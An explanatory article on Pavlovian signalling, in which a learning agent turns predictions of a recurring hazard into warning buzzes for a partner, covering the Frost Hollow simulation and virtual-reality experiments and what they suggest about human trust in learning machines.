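# Pavlovian signalling and the Frost Hollow experiments of Patrick Pilarski and colleagues

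## Where the idea came from and what the Frost Hollow task asks

Pavlovian signalling is a way for a machine to warn a partner of upcoming events. The machine keeps learning to predict some event, and a fixed rule turns each prediction into a message by switching a buzzer on if the prediction passes a set level and leaving it off otherwise. The partner, which may be another program or a person, decides how to respond. Patrick Pilarski and nine colleagues at DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the University of Alberta and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) defined the arrangement and tested it in 2021 and 2022. They used a task called Frost Hollow, in which a player gathers warmth from a sunbeam and must avoid a recurring cold wind.

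The work appeared in three papers that overlap heavily. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Parker and colleagues, December 2021) describes a pilot study in which one person, a member of the team, played Frost Hollow in virtual reality while a machine sent him warnings. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Johanson and colleagues, January 2022) defines Pavlovian signalling, tests it between two machines, and ends with a short summary of the human study. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, March 2022) gives a longer account of both studies and looks more closely at how the predictions behave. Brenneis and colleagues describe their pilot as playing a supporting role to that larger study. All three papers report human findings, but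 these come from the same ten sessions with the same man, so they count as one set of evidence.

### From Pavlov's dog to a message

Pavlovian signalling is named after Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist whose dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. Saliva takes a moment to flow, so a dog that starts salivating only when food arrives cannot swallow it at once. If a bell regularly rings before the food, the dog learns to expect food when it hears the bell and salivates early. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. They call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because the dog salivates in response to it without training, and the bell the conditioned stimulus.

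The dog has learned a prediction, and its response is still salivation, but earlier. This differs from the instrumental learning that B. F. Skinner studied, in which an animal tries out actions and repeats the ones that are rewarded. Dayan and Berridge (2014) draw the distinction that in Pavlovian learning the predictive cue triggers the response directly, whatever the response achieves. On their account, a dog would drool at the bell even if drooling gained it nothing.

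That rigidity can be a handicap for an animal, but it appeals to engineers because a system can learn to predict an event without rewards or trying different actions. It only needs to experience the event repeatedly. Pilarski and colleagues say conditioning is a robust and efficient way to learn because it involves no rewards or decisions.

Joseph Modayil, later a member of the Frost Hollow team, and Richard Sutton applied the idea to machines in a 2014 workshop paper, *Prediction Driven Behavior*. In their scheme, known as Pavlovian control, a program learns to predict a stimulus and performs one fixed action when the prediction rises above a threshold and another when it is below. The designer chooses both actions in advance, so the program only has to learn when the stimulus is coming. The designer also chooses the threshold, and the right value depends on how far ahead the program predicts,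 how accurate its predictions are and how long the action needs to take effect. Ashley Dalrymple and colleagues used Pavlovian control in 2020 to produce walking by electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

Pavlovian signalling is the special case of this scheme in which the fixed action is a message to another agent. Brenneis and colleagues still describe their buzzing machine as Pavlovian control, and note that the action may be a communication signal. Butcher and colleagues then defined the special case separately. In their definition, one agent learns predictions about some stretch of the future, a fixed rule turns them into signals, and the signals go to another agent that makes decisions. In the experiments, the predictions are general value functions, which are learned estimates of how much of a chosen quantity lies ahead.

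The definition also covers what the signal means to each agent. For the predicting agent, the signal has a definite meaning, because the designers have specified exactly what the prediction is about and what level of prediction triggers the signal. The receiver need not share any of this. A receiver that starts with no knowledge has to learn from experience what follows a buzz. Pilarski and colleagues add that the two agents may equally be two parts of one system, and they compare the arrangement to the way the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain involved in timing and fine movement, passes signals to the rest of the nervous system.

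The definition's wording loosened slightly between January and March. Butcher and colleagues describe the mapping from predictions to signals as "fixed", while Pilarski and colleagues call it "defined", which would allow the mapping to change over time. However, all the main experiments use a constant threshold and a single-bit signal that is either on or off.

### Between designed signals and learned ones

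A parking sensor beeps at a distance set by its maker, and that distance never changes. Most machine signals are fixed in this way. Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) write in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* that most of the feedback researchers have tried to build into artificial limbs is also fixed, with a sensor driving a buzzer through a mapping that never adapts to the wearer. Such signals are predictable and easy to build, but they cannot adjust to changes in the user or the surroundings.

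At the other extreme, two agents can start with meaningless symbols and learn together what to send and how to interpret it. This approach could be far more flexible, and the designer does not have to work out a code. But it is difficult, because each agent has to learn while its partner's behaviour is also changing, and the pair may need a great deal of experience before they settle on a shared code.

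In Pavlovian signalling, the predictions adapt for as long as the machine runs, but the rule that turns them into signals is fixed. The receiver therefore has to cope only with changes in the predictions. The team presents this as a step from designed signals to learned communication. Their experiments show how quickly the predictions become usable, but they do not include a comparison with a pair of agents that learn all of their signalling in Frost Hollow. The claim that such a pair would be slower rests on other research that the team cites.

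Members of the group had been passing learned predictions to people for years before the practice was called Pavlovian signalling, mostly to users of robot arms, who get little or no feeling back from the device. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014), in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*, reported early trials in which a robot limb learned to predict the strain of an impact and passed the prediction on to its user. Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski (2016), in *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions*, worked on an arm that switched control from one joint to another by itself. They had it vibrate on the user's forearm, faster as its prediction of a switch rose. The experiment had one subject, who needed to make fewer switches by hand with this cue. In 2019 Pilarski and others turned predictions about good foraging spots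 into sounds for a person in virtual reality.

The study most similar to Frost Hollow is the fuller limb study by Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (2019). Five able-bodied people, blindfolded and listening to music, steered a robot arm back and forth between two walls and tried not to strike them hard. In one round a vibration came on when the arm was already pressing against a wall, and in another it came on when the predicted load on the motor crossed a fixed threshold. Average load was lower with the predictive vibration, and the difference was statistically significant. This is decent evidence that an early warning can be more useful than a prompt report of contact, but everyone did the predictive round last and had more practice by then.

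### Why partners need signals

Frost Hollow also belongs to the study of joint action, in which two or more agents coordinate their actions in time and space toward a shared goal. Pilarski and colleagues borrow a standard example, in which two people carry a large table out into a yard. The two people look at each other, nod and lift, then each keeps predicting what the other will do next. They need very little signalling while both can see the way ahead, but when one is walking backwards towards a step, the other needs to call out a warning.

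In Frost Hollow, the predicting agent keeps time for the receiver. It tracks the time since the last gust and learns to predict the next one from it. Its only input is whether the wind is blowing at this moment, which the receiver also knows. The receiver also knows where it is standing and how much heat it has collected, and only it can move. A machine receiver has no timer, but a human receiver can count seconds, though unreliably, and so may use the signal either instead of counting or to check the count.

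### The rules of the task

Frost Hollow is set in a clearing in a winter forest. A sunbeam falls on the middle of the clearing, and a player who stands in the beam collects heat at a steady rate. Once the player has a full load of heat, they can exchange it for one point of reward and start collecting again from zero. The aim is to earn as many points as possible before time runs out.

Occasionally a cold wind, the hazard, sweeps the clearing. It covers the sunbeam and a large area around it, and any player caught there loses all the heat collected since the last point. There is no other penalty, and points already earned are safe. A player who shelters among the trees at the edge of the clearing keeps the heat and can return to the beam with it after the wind passes.

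In the main versions of the task, a full load of heat takes longer to collect than the wind ever stays away. A player who stayed in the beam would lose every load before completing it, so each point requires at least one well-timed retreat to protect the heat already collected.

The player has to start retreating before the wind begins. The shelter is some distance from the beam, three moves away in the machine version, and the wind does its damage almost at once. In virtual reality, a fifth of a second in the wind is enough to empty even a full gauge, and nobody can walk a metre in that time. There is no warning in the clearing before the wind starts, so the player must judge when to leave from elapsed time alone. Leaving too late is worse than leaving too soon, because the player loses everything gathered so far rather than a few moments of sunshine.

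The team based the task on animal timing experiments, particularly trace conditioning, in which a silent gap separates the cue from the event and the animal has to bridge the gap from memory. In Frost Hollow, one gust of wind is the cue and the next gust is the event. The task also avoids a problem that Parker and colleagues had with the robot arm in 2019. When a user heeds the warnings and stops hitting the walls, a machine that is still learning gradually stops predicting collisions, so Parker's team had to freeze the learning before the test rounds. The wind in Frost Hollow blows whether or not the player avoids it, so the predicting agent always gets more examples to learn from.

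How hard the wind is to predict depends on its schedule. The researchers used three schedules, always with gusts of constant length, and did not change the schedule during a run.

On the fixed schedule, the time between hazards never changes, so an agent with an adequate clock has only one interval to learn. Once it has learned that interval, its warnings can be nearly perfect.

On the random schedule, each interval is drawn independently from a set range. In the virtual-reality version, for example, the quiet spell lasts from 12 to 22 seconds. Even an ideal predictor can learn only the range and how likely each length is. A warning early enough for the shortest spell will send the player to shelter earlier than necessary on most of the others.

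The drifting schedule changes each interval a little from the one before, within limits. After a quiet spell of 16 seconds, the next may last anywhere from 14 to 18 seconds, and the following change starts from that new length. Recent intervals are therefore a better guide than older ones, and a machine that stopped learning would gradually become less accurate. Of the three schedules, this one gives the clearest reason to use a predictor that keeps adapting while in use.

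### A version for machines and a version for a person

For machine players, the clearing is a row of seven positions, with the sunbeam in the middle and shelter at either end. At each time step the player moves one position left or right or stays where it is, and the game doesn't advance until it has chosen. For human players, the team built the forest in virtual reality, and the game runs in real time. The player wears a headset and walks around a real space of 3 metres by 2, holding a controller in each hand. The left controller vibrates while the wind blows, and the right one vibrates when the predicting agent signals.

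The designers matched the two versions as closely as they could, treating one tick of the machine version as about half a second of real time and choosing distances and intervals that require similar decisions. The predicting agent needed only small adjustments to move from one to the other. The receivers differ much more. The machine receiver starts with no information about what the signal means and has thousands of episodes to learn it, while the one human participant knew from the start what the buzz meant and how the agent producing it learned.

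## How the agent learns when to signal, and how a machine partner used it

At every time step, the predicting agent in Frost Hollow receives one bit, which is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, and sends out one bit, the signal. It uses a learned formula to turn a clock's reading into a prediction, then compares the prediction with a threshold to set the signal on or off.

### Four ways of keeping time

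The agent needs a clock because its input is 0 throughout the quiet spell, so the moment just after one gust looks the same as the moment just before the next. *From eye-blinks to state construction* (Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in trace conditioning. A prediction based only on whether the cue is present cannot grow during the silent gap, because that input does not change. Pilarski and colleagues give their predicting agent the same kind of input, the wind bit, and add a clock.

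The clock is a row of positions, with exactly one active at any moment. In the version called the bit cascade, the active position moves one place per time step and returns to the start when a gust ends. The row is longer than the longest quiet spell, so every moment has its own position.

The tile-coded trace restarts in the same way but gradually slows down. After *t* steps it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−*at*) of the row, where *a* is a decay constant. On a row of ten positions with *a* set to 0.6, for example, it reaches the last position at the fourth step and stays there. The agent cannot tell later moments apart, a problem known as temporal aliasing.

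The oscillator also moves one place per step, but it ignores the wind and restarts after a set number of steps, which the team matched to the fixed schedule. The fourth version has a single position that is always active, which machine-learning researchers call a bias unit. It doesn't track time, so an agent that relies on it can only distinguish wind from calm.

People designed all four by hand. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, could in principle learn its own way of keeping time, but when Rafiee and colleagues tested such networks, the predictions got worse as the silent gap grew longer. The Frost Hollow team kept to simple clocks and learning methods for speed and stability.

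### Learning the prediction

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. A general value function applies the same mathematics to any quantity the agent can observe. It estimates the expected value of this sum:

$$G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}C_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}C_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here *t* is the current time step and *C*, the cumulant, is the quantity to add up. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later values, and a discount of 0 ends the sum. A full definition also includes a policy, π, the way of behaving that the prediction assumes. In Frost Hollow the policy makes no difference, because the wind blows whatever the player does.

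Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, had shown that such predictions take so little computation that a robot could learn 2,160 of them at once using a laptop. They set the timescale of each prediction through its discount, γ, with a timescale of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A discount of 0.9 therefore gives a timescale of about ten steps, the length of one cycle of wind and calm in the simplest Frost Hollow setting.

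The agent cannot calculate the sum directly, because it lies in the future. Instead it uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with the one made a step later. The prediction is

$$V_t = w_t^\top x_t$$

where *x* is the list of features (the wind bit and the clock positions, each 0 or 1) and *w* is a list of weights, one for each feature. The formula multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Only one clock position is active at a time, so in calm weather the prediction is simply that position's weight. After each step, the version of the method called TD(λ) makes three calculations:

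$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}w_t^\top x_{t+1} - w_t^\top x_t$$

$$e_t = \gamma_t \lambda e_{t-1} + x_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha \delta_t e_t$$

The error δ is the difference between the old prediction and a better-informed one, which combines what the agent has just observed with its discounted prediction for the next moment. The trace *e* is a fading record of recently active features, so each error corrects the weights of features from several earlier moments as well as the latest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the trace fades, and the learning rate α controls the size of the correction.

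In the team's prediction experiments, α was 0.1, λ was 0.9 and all weights started at zero. If the cumulant is the wind bit and the discount is 0.9, the weights stay at zero until the first gust, when the first windy step produces an error of 1. The weight for the clock position just before the gust rises by 0.1, the one before that by 0.081, and the one before that by about 0.066. Over many gusts, each weight settles near the value that usually follows its moment in the cycle.

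### From prediction to signal

The team tried two kinds of prediction. The accumulation prediction uses the wind bit as its cumulant and a discount of 0.9, so it predicts a discounted count of the windy steps ahead. The prediction rises as a gust approaches, and the signal comes on when it exceeds 2.05.

For the countdown prediction, the cumulant is always 1, and the discount is 1 in calm weather and 0 when the wind blows. The sum is then the number of steps until the next gust. It falls as the gust approaches, and the signal comes on when it is 3 or below. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, use the same construction to estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. They count operating steps and set the discount to 0 at failure.

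The published settings are enough to calculate what a perfect learner would predict. If the wind blows for two steps out of every ten, then one step before a gust, the next two steps contribute 1 + 0.9 to the accumulation prediction. Each later gust contributes 0.9^10 times as much as the one before it, so the total is 1.9/(1 − 0.9^10), or about 2.92. Each step further back from the gust multiplies that total by 0.9.

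| Moment in the cycle | Accumulation prediction | Signal | Countdown prediction | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps before the gust | 1.91 | off | 5 | off |
| 4 steps before | 2.13 | on | 4 | off |
| 3 steps before | 2.36 | on | 3 | on |
| 2 steps before | 2.63 | on | 2 | on |
| 1 step before | 2.92 | on | 1 | on |
| First windy step | 2.13 | on | 1 | on |
| Second windy step | 1.26 | off | 9 | off |

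Shelter is three moves from the beam. The accumulation signal comes on four steps ahead, which leaves one step to spare. The countdown signal gives exactly the time needed, so if the learned value is slightly above 3 at the critical moment, the warning comes a step too late. The accumulation prediction would have to be about 0.3 too low to cause the same delay.

The amount of notice the accumulation threshold gives varies with the length of the cycle, because the sum also includes gusts after the next one. A threshold of 2.05 would give five steps' notice on a steady eight-step cycle and three on a steady thirteen-step cycle. Pilarski and colleagues give eight to thirteen steps as the range for the schedules that vary, so an accurate accumulation signal would be early enough across that range. For the random runs specifically, both they and Butcher and colleagues give a range of 5 to 10.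 Pilarski's team chose both thresholds with the distance to shelter in mind, so the amount of warning reflects their knowledge as well as the agent's learning.

On the fixed schedule, the predictions settled within about 500 steps, or 50 gusts. Accumulation signals were consistent after about 200 steps. The countdown agent signalled constantly at first because its predictions started at zero, below the threshold. It started switching the signal off after roughly 100 steps.

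The errors never disappeared on the random and drifting schedules. Even late in learning, the agent sometimes failed to signal before a gust, mostly when it used the countdown. A lower learning rate made the predictions steadier but slower to adjust to a change.

*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this trade-off by dividing an estimate into a stable part and a fast-changing part, each with its own features. In simulated navigation tasks, this arrangement adapted faster and retained more of what it had learned earlier.

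### What the receiver had to learn

The machine receiver learns by trial and error, using a standard method called Expected Sarsa. It keeps a table of estimates of the future reward for each action in each situation. There are a little over 300 situations, each a combination of position, wind, collected heat and signal. After each action, the receiver moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received plus the average of its estimates for the possible next actions, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but picks at random 1% or 10% of the time, depending on the run. All estimates start high, which encourages it to try every action.

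In the main experiments a full load was 6 units of heat, and the beam supplied 0.5 per step, so filling up took twelve steps. On the fixed schedule each quiet spell lasted only eight. The best plan is to spend six steps in the beam, carry 3 units to shelter, return after the gust and collect the other 3 just before the next one. The receiver can ignore that next gust because its heat has just been converted into a point and it has none left to lose. This plan earns one point every two gusts, or 50 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, which is the maximum the team reports. A receiver that hid from every gust would get at most four steps in the beam per cycle and score about 33, so to do well the receiver has to learn when to disregard the signal as well as when to act on it.

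Butcher and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 episodes. Without signals, the receiver earned nothing, largely because it was designed without memory. It passes through the same positions with the same heat and no wind on its way to shelter and on its way back, so a fixed rule based on those observations cannot send it in the right direction both times. The signal lets it tell the two journeys apart. The experiment therefore shows that signals were essential to a receiver with no clock or memory. The team did not test a receiver that had either.

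For comparison, the team paired the receiver with an oracle, a program that had the exact time of the next gust and switched the signal on three steps before it. Receivers with an oracle often scored highest. In the best cases, receivers with a learning predictor matched them or came close, and with nearly all the learning predictors, receivers scored consistently on all three schedules.

The agent's predictions settled in half an episode, while the receiver took roughly 600 episodes, or 600,000 steps, to approach its final score. On the fixed schedule, the signal was therefore stable for almost all of the receiver's training. The receiver learned more slowly partly because its job is harder. It must complete a long sequence of moves before it scores its first point, whereas the predicting agent adjusts only a handful of weights and gets feedback from every gust.

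Replacing Expected Sarsa with two related methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, made little difference, although Q-learning was unstable when paired with the oracle. More random exploration removed the instability but lowered the final score.

### Useful signals from poor predictions

The choice of clock mattered less than the learning rate and the schedule. On the fixed schedule, the bit cascade did better than the clocks with more aliasing, and on the other two it did about as well. This ordering did not hold for the human participant. More surprisingly, the constant was competitive on all three schedules when its learning rate was 0.1.

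An agent whose only input is a constant cannot represent elapsed time in that input, but its weight keeps changing. With the accumulation prediction, each gust pushes the weight up and it sinks during the calm that follows, so its value roughly tracks how long ago the wind blew. The resulting predictions move in the wrong direction, with the accumulation falling before a gust and the countdown rising. This would mislead a receiver programmed to run for shelter whenever the signal came on, but a receiver that learns what the signal means can presumably learn to treat the switch to off as its warning.

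The constant was much less dependable with a learning rate of 0.01. With the accumulation prediction, it led to about 29.9 points per episode on the fixed schedule and less than 0.01 on the other two. With the countdown, it led to almost no points on any schedule. The thresholds probably explain much of this. The ideal accumulation prediction averages 2.0 over a ten-step cycle, so even a small swing around that level can cross the threshold of 2.05. The ideal countdown prediction averages 4.6, far from its threshold of 3.

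The oscillator failed for a different reason. It behaved exactly like the bit cascade on the fixed schedule, but once the intervals varied, its positions no longer corresponded to any particular time since the last gust, so its predictions were of no use to the receiver.

Accurate signals could also lower a receiver's score. When the team reduced a full load to 4 units, a receiver could collect it in eight steps in the beam, exactly the length of the quiet spell on the fixed schedule. It could then earn a point every cycle just by standing in the beam, and receivers without signals learned to do so. Receivers with the oracle scored lower. According to the team, the extra bit gave them more situations to learn about, and they had to discover that it was irrelevant.

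In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) had already argued that a prediction's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. In one of their examples, an agent in the video game Minecraft predicts whether it could touch a wall. A version with only a constant feature had the lower measured error, but it only tracked what the agent had just felt and was useless for building further predictions. In Frost Hollow, by contrast, tracking the recent past can help, because gusts recur and the time since the last one helps predict the next. A prediction's usefulness therefore depends on the task and on what the receiver can do with it.

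Frost Hollow is a small test of these ideas, with seven positions, one kind of event and settings that the team tuned by search. It also cannot show how to stop a machine from forgetting hazards that its own warnings help it avoid. Parker and colleagues returned to that problem in 2023, with a robot arm that swung between two walls and reversed whenever it received a warning of contact. The team expected off-policy learning, which learns about a way of behaving other than the one in use, to solve the problem, but the off-policy method they tried led to more collisions than ordinary TD(λ) with λ at 0.9. Basing the warning on the prediction for a position slightly ahead of the arm worked for the automated arm, because it did not reach that position and so did not unlearn the prediction. With a large enough look-ahead, the arm touched each wall once and then avoided both.

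## How one person used and trusted the signals in virtual reality

In the simulations, a receiver spent thousands of episodes with the same predicting agent. The person who played Frost Hollow in virtual reality had only five minutes with each one, because the team reset the agent's weights to zero before every trial. He had to decide how much to rely on each agent while it was still learning.

### One player, ninety trials

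COVID-19 restrictions prevented the team from recruiting outsiders as planned, so a 40-year-old man from the study team took part. He played ten sessions over about a month, each with nine five-minute trials. The trials covered every combination of the three schedules and three agent conditions: no agent, an agent with a bit cascade, and an agent with a tile-coded trace.

The heat gauge took 26.67 seconds to fill in the sunbeam, longer than any calm spell. The basic cycle lasted 20 seconds, including four seconds of wind, so a typical trial had 240 seconds of calm, enough for at most nine points.

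The player could count in his head but could not use a watch. Pilarski and colleagues describe several measures that made counting harder, including a background wind noise that looped every seven seconds and bird calls at irregular intervals. The gauge also lit up only when it was at least nine-tenths full, so until the last 2.7 seconds of filling he had to keep track of his heat as well as the time.

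He had not practised with the final versions of the two agents, but he knew how both learned. To stop him from working out which agent or schedule he had, the team shuffled the trials and varied the starting interval on the fixed and drifting schedules. He saw only a session number and a trial number. The team grouped the trials without an agent at the start or end of a session, since he would have recognised them anyway from the lack of buzzing.

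One colleague analysed the measurements and another analysed the notes the player wrote after each session. They worked separately and compared results only at the end, and the player saw none of the data until they had finished. This was careful work for a pilot study, but an expert might still have recognised an agent from the timing of its buzzes.

### Fewer hits, but no more points

Brenneis and colleagues compared the three kinds of help on each schedule, matching trials from the same session. In the table below, a p value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of help had no effect. The team treated values below 0.05 as significant.

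| Schedule | Points scored | Time in the wind | Heat collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No significant difference (p = 0.076) | Less with either agent than with none (bit cascade p = 0.043, tile-coded trace p = 0.015) | No significant difference (p = 0.50) |
| Drifting | No significant difference (p = 0.49) | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | Less with the tile-coded trace than with the bit cascade (p = 0.021) |
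| Random | No significant difference (p = 0.72) | Less with the tile-coded trace than with no agent or the bit cascade (both p = 0.028) | Less with the tile-coded trace than with no agent (p = 0.015) or the bit cascade (p = 0.033) |

The clearest benefit came on the fixed schedule, where either agent reduced the time he spent in the wind. The evidence for the tile-coded trace is consistent, though it covers only this one man. After correction for multiple comparisons, 0.015 is the lowest p-value this test can give for ten sessions, which implies that he did better with the trace than without an agent in all ten.

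On the random schedule, the tile-coded trace made him more cautious. The wind caught him less often, but he also spent less time in the sunbeam, and his score stayed about the same. Score is a crude measure here, because nobody could earn more than a handful of points in a trial, and a small improvement could easily go undetected in ten sessions. Butcher and colleagues and Pilarski and colleagues both list score among the outcomes that changed with signalling, without separating the person's results from the machines'. His data support a reduction in mistakes on two of the three schedules, but not a change in score.

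### Why the coarser clock was ready sooner

Brenneis and colleagues put the shortest useful warning at 0.89 seconds, not counting reaction time. The true figure may be a little higher, because the player walked at an average of 0.89 metres per second and had about a metre to cover.

The agents' settings allowed for this. They updated their predictions about every 8 milliseconds, with a discount of 0.99 and a threshold of 10. An ideal accumulation prediction is close to 100 at the start of a four-second gust, and it is 1% lower for each update before that. The prediction would therefore cross the threshold about 1.8 seconds before the gust, leaving nearly a second to react.

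The agents differed in how soon they approached that ideal. On the fixed schedule, the tile-coded trace gave reliably useful signals after the second gust, while the bit cascade needed six or seven. On a 20-second cycle, the trace therefore took about 40 seconds and the cascade took two minutes or more of a five-minute trial.

The reason is how long the clock stays at each position, because the agent corrects a position's weight mainly while that position is active. In this version, the clock keeps running during a gust and restarts when the gust ends. The bit cascade moves to a new position every half second, so a four-second gust spreads across eight or nine positions and each gets only about 60 corrections. The tile-coded trace has slowed so much by then that the whole gust falls within one or two positions. Their weights receive hundreds of corrections per gust, and the prediction soon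 reaches the threshold.

Wide steps also help when a gust arrives late. In one random-schedule trial, the third gust came much later than the first two. The bit cascade had moved into positions it had never reached before, so it had learned nothing there, while the tile-coded trace already had a position that covered that time. The disadvantage of wide steps is temporal aliasing, so the bit cascade predicts more accurately once it has had time to learn.

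In the simulations, the coarser clock had given receivers no such advantage. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the result changed because a person can form an idea of how the agent works and plan around it. A simpler explanation is that the person faced a slow start in every trial, while a machine receiver kept the same predicting agent throughout its training, so a slow start had almost no effect on its results. Resetting the machine receiver's predicting agent every fifteen gusts would show how much of the difference comes from these slow starts.

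The result also does not show that coarse clocks suit people better in general. The team chose the threshold and step widths so that both agents would give similar notice late in a trial. According to Brenneis and colleagues, a lower threshold or wider steps would probably have made the bit cascade useful sooner. They recommend choosing such settings with both early and late learning in mind.

### What he did with the buzz

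With the tile-coded trace, the player nearly always left the sunbeam after the signal, and on the fixed schedule he did so from as early as the second or third gust. With the bit cascade, he was much more likely to leave before the signal, and on the fixed schedule he relied on his own timing throughout. On the other two schedules, he eventually moved after either agent's signal, though more readily with the tile-coded trace.

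The player may not have trusted one agent more than the other, even if he seemed to obey it more, because the order of signal and departure depends on the agent's timing as well as the player's. Someone who always leaves two seconds before a gust will seem to obey a signal that comes three seconds ahead and to ignore one that comes one second ahead. Pilarski and colleagues found that his departure times, measured against the gusts, differed little between the kinds of help compared with how much they varied overall. Much of the apparent difference in obedience could therefore come from the tile-coded trace signalling earlier.

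According to his notes, when a buzz came too late to act on, he used it as a "checksum", a way to check his own counting. This may explain why the bit cascade reduced his time in the wind on the fixed schedule even though he left before it buzzed.

He also used the buzz to work out which schedule he was on. If the gap between buzz and gust kept changing, for instance, he could adjust his counting to match. In later sessions he stopped trying to identify the schedule and went by his sense of how soon the wind would follow a buzz.

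Sometimes he heard the signal, saw that the gauge was almost full and stayed in the sunbeam, hoping the gauge would fill before the wind arrived. The logs contain 14 points scored between a signal and the following gust, 13 of them with the tile-coded trace. When he stayed too long and lost his heat, there was no point to record, so the logs don't show how often he took this risk or whether it was worthwhile.

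### Letting his mind wander

Counting tired him, and at the top of his notes for the second session he wrote, "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh." He could let his attention drift for a moment only when he had an agent, because the buzz would alert him. He could do this even when he was still counting.

Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to something outside one's head. He did not always do it on purpose. In some trials he realised partway through a quiet spell, slightly panicked, that he had forgotten to start counting, but then the buzz came and he left in time. He thought he handed over the timing too eagerly, following the signals "earlier than I strategically should".

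Reliance is therefore not clear evidence of trust. A bored or tired player may rely on an agent because counting is unpleasant, before the agent has proved reliable. Pilarski and colleagues leave open whether trust leads people to offload work or the wish to offload work leads them to trust too soon. They think trust and offloading most likely develop together.

He could also go back to timing his own departures when the agent's signals were unreliable. In one random-schedule trial with the bit cascade, the agent gave its first useful signal at the fourth gust but then failed to signal reliably for five of the next six, and the wind caught him several times. By the eleventh gust he was relying on his own timing again and leaving so early that he lost a good deal of sunbeam time.

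The relief he describes is plausible, but the study did not measure mental effort. Karki and Albutihe (2024), in *Assessing The affect of Predictability on Interaction With AI in VR*, measured it in 21 people who moved objects in virtual reality. Participants finished faster when the AI behaved predictably than when it behaved unpredictably or when they worked by hand. They described the predictable version as smooth and satisfying, but their ratings of workload did not differ significantly.

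### How strong is the evidence about trust?

Brenneis and colleagues suggest that trust may depend mainly on early experience with an agent, while it is still becoming competent, and that fast learning may matter more for trust than accuracy. They add that the pilot was too limited to support firm conclusions. The best support for their suggestions is the player's remark that he came to trust an agent quickly "when it learned fast".

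The team never asked him to rate his trust. His notes covered whole sessions of nine trials, so nobody could match a comment about trust to a particular type of agent. The winning bets are also weak evidence of trust because, as both papers acknowledge, the tile-coded trace gave him more notice than he needed to escape, leaving time to gamble that the bit cascade did not allow.

The tile-coded trace became useful sooner and also gave longer warnings, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Brenneis and colleagues recommend adding an agent that has finished learning before the trial begins, as a baseline for the effect of learning during use. Isolating the effect of early experience would also require the agents to give equally long warnings.

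The player's expertise also matters. He knew that if an agent gave poor signals in the first minute, it was probably still learning and likely to improve. A newcomer might dismiss the agent or obey it from the first buzz. Newcomers would be learning the task alongside the agent, and Brenneis and colleagues expect this to affect trust but do not predict how.

For a larger study, Pilarski and colleagues propose recruiting participants with varied experience of learning machines and measuring trust directly, in a way that can follow changes during a trial. One idea is to offer players a second, demanding task while they collect heat. Players who took it up would have to leave the timekeeping to the agent, so the time they spent on the second task would show how much they relied on the agent. Given what this player wrote about boredom, the study would also need to ask players about trust. The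 researchers expect those questions to be awkward, because people may stop thinking about trust once they have it. They also suggest testing an agent whose clock adapts its steps to combine fast early learning with accuracy later.

### What later studies add

No one appears to have published a repeat of Frost Hollow with more participants. The closest follow-ups come from the same research group and use robotic limbs.

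Parker and colleagues also had a single participant, who faced away from the robot arm and steered it between two walls by sound. A look-ahead of two positions had been enough for the automated arm, but the person kept hitting the walls with it. With four, the person still hit a wall once in a trial of 50 back-and-forth movements. The team attributes the collisions to a delay in the sound and the participant's reaction time. The result supports the suspicion that some of the tile-coded trace's advantage in Frost Hollow came from its longer warnings.

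In a larger experiment, reported in Parker's *Learning to Partner* (2024), sixteen people wore a simulated prosthetic hand and used it to move cups that deformed when squeezed. Half received direct feedback from the hand, and half received predictive feedback that the machine learned during use. Early on, the learned signals gave no warning and were less useful, but participants did not ignore them or turn against the device. This is evidence against the strongest version of the early-experience idea, in which a poor start permanently destroys a user's trust in a machine. However, the Frost Hollow player did not wear the agent on their arm, so the settings differ. Parker also found a gap between people's experience of the device and their measured performance with it, which is a reason for caution about the Frost Hollow player's notes.

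Two studies from outside the group look at how trust changes as people work with an AI. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 34 people as they judged whether faces were real or AI-generated over 560 trials. After each answer, participants saw the verdict of a supposed AI partner, which was programmed to disagree with them a quarter of the time. They rated the partner's reliability at regular intervals. Brain activity just before they answered correlated with later changes in those ratings, though the pattern differed considerably between people. Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people's confidence in their own judgement helps shape their trust in the machine.

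That fits a player who used the buzz to check his counting, but he could judge the signals more easily. He could tell from the wind within seconds whether a signal had been right, whereas the participants in the face study performed at chance and had no clear way to tell who was correct. In its assessment of the study, the journal also calls the experimental design incomplete because the task structure was unclear.

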